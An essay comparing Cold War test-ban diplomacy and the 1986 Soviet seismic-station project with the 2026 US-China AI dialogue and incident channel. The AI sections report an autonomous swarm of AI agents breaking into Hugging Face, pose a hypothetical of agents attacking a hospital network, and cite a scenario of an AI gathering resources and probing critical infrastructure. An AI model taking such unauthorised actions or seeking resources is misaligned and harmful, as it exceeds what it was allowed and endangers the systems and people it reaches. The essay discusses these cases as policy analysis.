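### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

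In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected the number on 28 December and raised technical objections to the stations. The three sites Khrushchev had named were outside the most earthquake-prone areas. Stations there would help detect tremors but would be less useful for identifying which were earthquakes, and Kennedy wanted several near Kamchatka and Tashkent. The British government had reached a similar view. A minister told Parliament on 19 December that well-placed stations could help but could not replace all inspections (Hansard, 1962).

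Kennedy also explained that the Americans who signed the London statement had spoken only for themselves. None was a seismologist, and none had discussed it with responsible officials. Kennedy had been told that the black boxes were a Soviet proposal, while Khrushchev thought they were a British one with American support, so each leader believed that the other side had already moved towards his position. Khrushchev's mistake was understandable, since prominent Soviet scientists would hardly have signed such a statement without official approval.

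In January 1963 American and Soviet officials held ten meetings in New York and Washington, with British diplomats joining partway through. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and both sides exchanged information about background noise at possible sites. Khrushchev had also agreed to move two of his three stations. But the Soviet delegation would not accept more than three inspections and ended the talks on 31 January.

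The earlier American concessions had not helped. On 16 January the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the Americans had halved their demand because the original figure had no foundation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. His argument had some merit, because the number had fallen faster than the formula alone could justify. In February the Americans lowered their demand again, to seven, which must have strengthened the impression that they might eventually accept three.

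The difference between three and seven was not trivial, though. Suppose that 60 tremors a year remain unidentified, five of them are secret tests and inspectors choose *q* of the 60 at random. The chance that they visit at least one test site is

1 − C(55, *q*)/C(60, *q*)

where C(*n*, *q*) is the number of ways to choose *q* items from *n*. This is about 23 per cent for three inspections and 47 per cent for seven. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better, but they would still benefit from extra visits. Dean had another objection to a small quota. He thought the Americans would always keep one inspection in reserve, so that an allowance of two or three would in practice be closer to one.

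Kennedy also had to consider the Senate. Dyson had found at Cambridge that even well-travelled Soviet scientists could hardly imagine a government unable to carry out its own decisions. If Khrushchev thought the same way, he would probably have taken Kennedy's worries about Congress for an excuse.

The dispute damaged Khrushchev's confidence in the Americans. When Cousins visited him in April 1963 at Kennedy's request, Khrushchev was angry and suspicious, especially about the number of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. That summer the two governments and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban the rest, which they could detect without inspectors. Kennedy had wanted this as a first step since at least October 1962. Khrushchev had insisted on pairing it with a moratorium on underground tests,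 but he dropped the condition.

In mid-1963 Wiesner told Kennedy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, that the black boxes would add "relatively little" to the American detection system and make it harder to run. The Soviets were offering three and the Americans wanted seven. Wiesner thought Kennedy could accept three or do without them.

Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who links ideas generated at Pugwash conferences to the 1963 treaty. The London statement is weak support for that link because it dealt with underground tests, which the treaty left out. It kept the two leaders writing to each other about a test ban, which may have helped, but it also misled Khrushchev about how close their positions were.

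### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The idea of inviting foreign seismologists into the Soviet Union was also about 25 years old by 1986. In a 1961 letter now held by Oregon State University, Linus Pauling urged Khrushchev to invite American and British scientists, "especially seismologists", to work with Soviet colleagues, but nothing came of it at the time.

Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Committee of Soviet Scientists and advised the Central Committee on advanced weapons, had much better access than Pauling. von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, write that he and Mikhail Gorbachev had been friends since they were students, and that he went with Gorbachev to London in 1984. When Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Velikhov could take ideas directly to him.

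On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The offer was remarkable because Soviet officials were still reluctant to share full seismic recordings with the Group of Scientific Experts.

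In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), Velikhov says that before he spoke, he had already discussed the idea with Gorbachev and with Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, though formal permission came later.

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental organisation, was already arguing for stations around both countries' test sites. He presented his plan at a meeting in Moscow in May 1986, where Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman signed an agreement. It allowed the Americans to set up three stations within about 125 miles of the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists to set up three at similar distances from the Nevada site, on land the US government did not own (Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*). The stations would run for a year, after which the partners would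 decide whether to continue.

Velikhov urged the Americans to come within about a month. The Politburo discussed the project, and von Hippel and colleagues report strong opposition to opening the Soviet site first. On 25 June six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, signed a memo on the project. The party leadership accepted it on 9 July and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, as the National Security Archive's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) records.

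The Americans set up their first station the same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune, Bodin and colleagues, 1987). They installed about a dozen seismic devices in the Kazakh hills (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1986), and all three stations were in place by the end of August. Scientists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and other American universities worked there alongside staff from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth.

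### What the stations showed

The first result was political. Soviet governments had claimed for decades that foreign monitors would be spies, but American scientists were now living near the most important Soviet test site. Cochran told an audience of physicists that the project was meant to demonstrate seismic verification from inside a country (Cochran, 1987, in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*).

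The seismologists could also measure the background noise and how well the rock carried high-frequency waves, which help distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. In September 1987, they and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity. According to a paper held by the Federation of American Scientists, seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and a better way of using one type of wave made American estimates of the size of Soviet tests more accurate.

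But the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to monitor during the moratorium, and after testing resumed in February 1987 the Americans had to switch off their equipment during explosions. The project therefore showed that stations inside the country could work and that Moscow would sometimes allow them, but not that Moscow would let them record whatever happened.

Some Americans had doubts from the beginning, including a seismologist who told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science. The party's resolution proves him right, since it ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists. This does not make the measurements less reliable, because the Americans brought their own instruments.

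### Chernobyl, the moratorium and the scientists

The Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986 seems to have been less of a cause than its timing suggests. Velikhov had made the offer in Copenhagen six months earlier, and Cochran had been working on his plan before the accident.

The accident could still have helped, because Soviet secrecy in the first days had caused an international outcry and Gorbachev had good reason to show openness about nuclear matters. In his television address on Chernobyl on 14 May, he also extended the test moratorium until August. Velikhov came to the May meeting straight from the damaged reactor, where he had received a large dose of radiation. His work there must have added to his standing, but no published record of the Politburo's discussion shows that Chernobyl changed anyone's vote.

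The moratorium is a stronger explanation. Gorbachev wanted the United States to join it, and the usual American objection was that nobody could verify a test ban. Letting Americans measure tremors in Kazakhstan directly answered that objection. Without the moratorium, he would have had much less reason to invite them, and the military would have had tests to hide.

The invitation led to working stations so quickly because of the scientists. Gorbachev could have offered access to the US government, but Washington was not interested in the project. The NRDC could accept without White House permission, and it found seismologists, money and equipment within weeks. Velikhov's friendship with Gorbachev probably also protected the plan from its opponents in Moscow. Most of this account comes from participants, including Cochran and von Hippel, who naturally stress what they and Velikhov did. The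 resolution of 9 July at least confirms that the party was responding to an agreement the scientists had already made.

### The response in Washington

The Reagan administration did not join the moratorium, arguing that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. It also preferred its own method of measuring explosions, which used a cable buried close to the bomb. Velikhov said in July 1986 that the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed a joint one (Papers Past's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*).

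The administration also made the Soviet scientists' return visit difficult, treating it as a chance to bargain even though the Soviet government had approved the Americans' visit at the highest level. When Soviet seismologists came to the United States that November, the administration would let them visit the planned sites near the Nevada test site only if they also attended a demonstration of the cable method, and they declined.

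Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first recording from Kazakhstan. That day the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet moratorium continued. Von Hippel and colleagues present the vote as a result of the project, which probably helped, but the House had already passed a non-binding resolution in favour of test ban talks in February. In October House leaders dropped the binding measure shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

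Cooperation between the governments followed in 1988, when American and Soviet teams each measured an explosion at the other country's test site, using both seismometers and the cable method. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) covers such official work and describes unreliable monitoring as both a real source of mistrust and a pretext for delay. The seismologists in Kazakhstan could help with the mistrust, but they could not prevent delay when monitoring was only a pretext.

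Velikhov and the NRDC also kept working together beyond their original plan. In 1987 they took members of Congress and journalists to a Siberian radar that the US government said violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Two years later they arranged for American scientists to measure radiation from a Soviet warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea.

### What the cases have in common

Both plans began with a text that scientists from the two countries had signed, but Cochran's came much closer to passing the readiness test. Cochran's text stated how many stations each side would have, roughly where they would be, how long they would operate and who would run them. The London statement seems to have left the most contentious numbers to the governments, so Khrushchev and Kennedy could both approve of black boxes while imagining different systems.

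A trusted person also carried each plan to a leader, but this access caused a problem in 1962. Wiesner told Fedorov that a few inspections might start the bargaining, and his closeness to Kennedy made the remark sound like an offer. Moscow would probably have ignored the same remark from an ordinary professor. Velikhov avoided this problem in Copenhagen by discussing his proposal with Gorbachev and Akhromeev first.

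Before both Cuba and Chernobyl, the Soviet leader was already willing to act, whereas scientists campaigning against missile defences had to wait years for official interest. A shock may make a willing leader bolder or give him an argument against his generals. However, neither crisis made the US government accept the Soviet leader's terms. Gorbachev's consent was enough to put seismometers in Kazakhstan, but a test ban also needed Reagan's.

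The mistake of 1962 would have been easier to prevent. Dean reported his November conversation to Washington, and Kuznetsov presumably reported it to Moscow, but they did not write a joint record of what each had said. A single page in English and Russian, listing both "eight to ten" and "two or three", would have exposed the disagreement before Khrushchev made his offer.

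## What AI experts delivered after the shocks of 2026

Two shocks in 2026 gave today's expert networks their best chance so far of getting a proposal accepted in both Washington and Beijing. In the spring, Anthropic's briefings on its Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By the end of September, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a designated line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Experts had proposed both, but it is much harder to show that their proposals led the governments to act.

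### From Mythos to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May, a few weeks after Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called future talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three most important achievements. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took four months. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May without giving an agenda or a date.

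The attack on Hugging Face came in between. Lim and Kok describe the attackers as an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government was responsible. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had warned of this kind of confusion in May.

Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk in May, so the attack does not explain why the governments were talking, but it may help explain what the Americans proposed. In May Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, but by September his main proposal was an alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of agents. They also planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

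On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. Greer said the talks did not cover chip export controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese side did not say whether it accepted the notification proposal. The next day Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* that Trump had not yet decided whether to approve the proposal.

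The White House announced an agreement late on 25 September, after Kelly and colleagues had already written that the summit ended without one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text, which sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the agreement seventh.

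*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless unless someone argues in a crisis that an ordinary AI agent cannot cause an "SI incident".

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogue. He said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

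Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### Whether the channel works

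As of early December there was no public evidence that anyone could use the incident channel. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as a future US proposal on 3 October, a week after both governments had announced it. In his November speech Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a channel, which suggests that it was not yet in place. His account of Shenzhen in AsiaOne does not mention it. Neither government seems to have said whether the exchange they promised for November took place. They may have set up the channel quietly, since a crisis contact needs no publicity.

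Neither announcement names an agency that would answer an alert. The first alert might go to the offices of Bessent and He, who negotiated the arrangement, but trade and finance officials could not judge whether a swarm of agents had malfunctioned or followed orders. The American institute that tests models could probably help, but it cannot speak for the president. Whoever staffs the channel will have to bridge the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in both governments.

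The trigger is just as vague. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what the two governments would tell each other. Bessent's original test was whether an incident counted as a national security event. American officials could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack met that test, since the victim was a private company but the attack involved 700 agents acting on their own.

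The companies will also usually know first. Suppose an American company needs two days to realise that its AI agents are attacking a Chinese hospital network. Its lawyers spend a day deciding what to disclose, and several US agencies spend another day agreeing on a message. The alert would reach Beijing four days after the attack began, and the hospitals would probably have noticed the attack by then. A rule on when companies must report to their own government could save more time than a faster line between the capitals. Lim and Kok list the lack of private-sector involvement among the proposal's main gaps.

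Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told them that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis. The two governments have published none of these.

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. The American and Soviet governments signed the agreement for it on 20 June 1963. An annex specified the equipment, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The link opened on 30 August, 71 days after the signing. When the AI channel was 71 days old, in the first week of December, it had no published technical terms.

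### Where the idea came from

Several people can claim some credit for the 1963 hotline. Leo Szilard, who had attended the first Pugwash conference, suggested one to Khrushchev in person in 1960. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin also promoted the idea. At least as many people could claim some credit for the AI channel.

By August 2025, an article on the legal site Lawfare had proposed an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. It could use a new line or build on the hotline the two governments have had since 1998 and their separate military link, which dates from 2008. In one of the article's scenarios, an AI from a third country's leading laboratory starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and China and the United States might have only minutes to respond together.

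Chinese scholars made similar suggestions in the week of the Beijing summit. On 12 May Xiao called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. In early September, shortly before the Manhattan talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea.

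National leaders may have thought of an emergency line for AI earlier. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about "a red phone for AI" when they met President Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Julian Gewirtz's recollection that Biden's officials had to push a reluctant China to discuss AI safety at all. The article also reports that Chinese delegates at the 2024 Geneva talks dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Xi may have liked the idea of an emergency line while his diplomats disliked the rest of the American agenda.

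No official or dialogue participant seems to have said publicly who suggested the channel to Bessent. Berkowitz reports only that Bessent focused on creating it in the talks before the summit. Experts may have given officials the idea or made them readier to accept it, or officials may have thought of it on their own.

If experts supplied the idea, someone must have carried it to the Treasury, most likely between May and September. One opportunity was a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August, which had AI on its agenda and included Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Biden's officials had used unofficial dialogues to float ideas, so Trump's could have done the same. But nobody has produced a memo showing that this happened, or a recollection like Roland Timerbaev's, which at least placed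 the scholars' messages on missile defence in a Soviet file.

The fact that experts published the idea first is only weak evidence that Bessent got it from them. If he did, a researcher would almost certainly find it in their earlier writing. But experts have proposed so many measures that a researcher would probably find it there even if Bessent had thought of it himself. Suppose the two probabilities are 99 and 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, finding the idea in the earlier texts multiplies the odds that experts supplied it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. This would raise an initial probability of 50 per cent to about 52 per cent.

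Officials could easily have managed without the experts. Hotlines are a standard diplomatic tool, and at the same summit the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials were also meeting directly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with his Chinese counterparts at another G20 meeting the same week.

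Experts are more likely to have prepared officials to accept the channel, especially in Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry relies heavily on outside specialists for AI, and some of them had publicly asked for something similar four months earlier. The government then accepted the American proposal within six days, which would have been easier if its officials already knew the arguments. But it was accepting a single sentence that required nothing specific of it, and a government can do that quickly without preparation.

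The case that the dialogues prepared Washington is weaker. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua explored new issues before the governments had fully developed their positions, but it is describing its own work and does not mention the channel. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in an article after leaving office that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Anthropic's briefings on Mythos probably did more than the dialogues to change minds in this administration.

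Better evidence of the experts' influence may appear if the governments write rules for the channel. The present agreement is too short to contain anything distinctive, but rules that set up a standing meeting on Godek and Elmgren's model, or that used incident categories from Tsinghua, would suggest whose work the governments had drawn on. In 1962, Khrushchev named the scientists who proposed the black boxes in his letter to Kennedy, which made their influence much easier for historians to trace.

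### What the governments left out

Neither government's September announcement includes a red line on what AI systems may do. The nearest thing to one is the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In May, Sun Chenghao had proposed that the two countries build on the 2024 statement with more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks, and red lines both could accept. The Shenzhen understanding has none of this detail, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

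Even Bessent's description leaves its scope unclear. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then said it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the start of a war. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or that an officer switched the system on that morning. The word could cause the same trouble as Kennedy's "modest number" of inspections in 1962. A written text would at least show whether Xi agreed to the broad or the narrow version.

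Calls for a slowdown had less success. In September OpenAI's chief scientist advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had common safety standards, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Anthropic had written in June that slower development "would likely be a good thing", though it admitted that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. The US and Chinese governments both disliked the idea. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports, while Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

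Trump also did not share the scientists' alarm. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Xi's words are closer to the scientists' language, but China was no keener on limits. In July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). A Chinese official who believed this would have had little reason to offer restraint.

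Joint testing made partial progress. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the two countries start with talks on how to test models for extreme risks. It noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results similar to his company's. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices is close to this. But exchanging methods is much less than testing a model together, and there seems to be no public sign that even the exchange has begun. There may also be less to exchange than Carnegie hoped. The column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

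The channel probably succeeded where these ideas failed because it required so few concessions. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes enforceable limits on American AI, but it supported crisis channels as early as May because they would not constrain American companies. Scientists do not need to be persuasive to win a measure that even opponents of regulation support, so the channel is a poor test of whether today's networks could secure something more demanding, such as a delay to a frontier model. The scientists had put red lines in writing and presented them to Chinese officials in 2024, but neither president wanted them enough to accept limits on his own country's companies.

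### Calls that nobody answered

Sceptics of the incident channel can point to the poor record of earlier US-China hotlines. Lim and Kok recall that when American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, although the presidential hotline was about a year old. In February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin used the military link to call about the Chinese balloon, but the call went unanswered. Kimmel cites this as a warning. China's defence ministry later said that the United States, which had just shot the balloon down, had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

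That explanation suggests a better phone line would not have helped. Both times, Washington was calling about something it had just done, and Chinese leaders may have thought that answering would make them look weak or willing to forgive. An alert that began "our agents have attacked your hospitals, but we did not order it" would put Chinese leaders in the same position.

The Moscow–Washington line has a better record. Kosygin used it in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours, and he and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages within a week. Neither had started the war, and both wanted to stay out of it. By analogy, the AI channel is more likely to work when a criminal group or a company in a third country threatens both sides, as in the Lawfare scenario. The governments' work on drugs gives this some support. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says police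 in the two countries jointly solved several recent cases and arrested dozens of suspects.

The usual reply to sceptics is that regular contact matters more than the line itself. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. People who meet every few months know whom to call and what the other side means by an "incident". They can correct small misunderstandings before these become dangerous. Godek and Elmgren think the two governments can keep such talks going if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both get something useful from the talks.

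But an unrelated dispute can interrupt even regular talks. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by cancelling or suspending several dialogues. They included cooperation against illegal drugs and the maritime safety talks that Godek and Elmgren use as a model, which resumed only in April 2024. A dispute over Taiwan or chips could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way, possibly just as the risk of a misunderstanding rose.

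The unofficial dialogues could help most here. Officials could use them to float ideas for reviving the AI channel, as they did for the military talks after 2022. Experts who already knew each other could at least explain to their governments why nobody was answering.

The governments could also test the AI channel with little effort. Operators on the 1963 link sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature. On the AI channel, each side could report an invented incident once a month, and the other would acknowledge it within an hour. This would require named staff and an agreed form. If one government stopped replying, the other would find out before it had a real incident to report.
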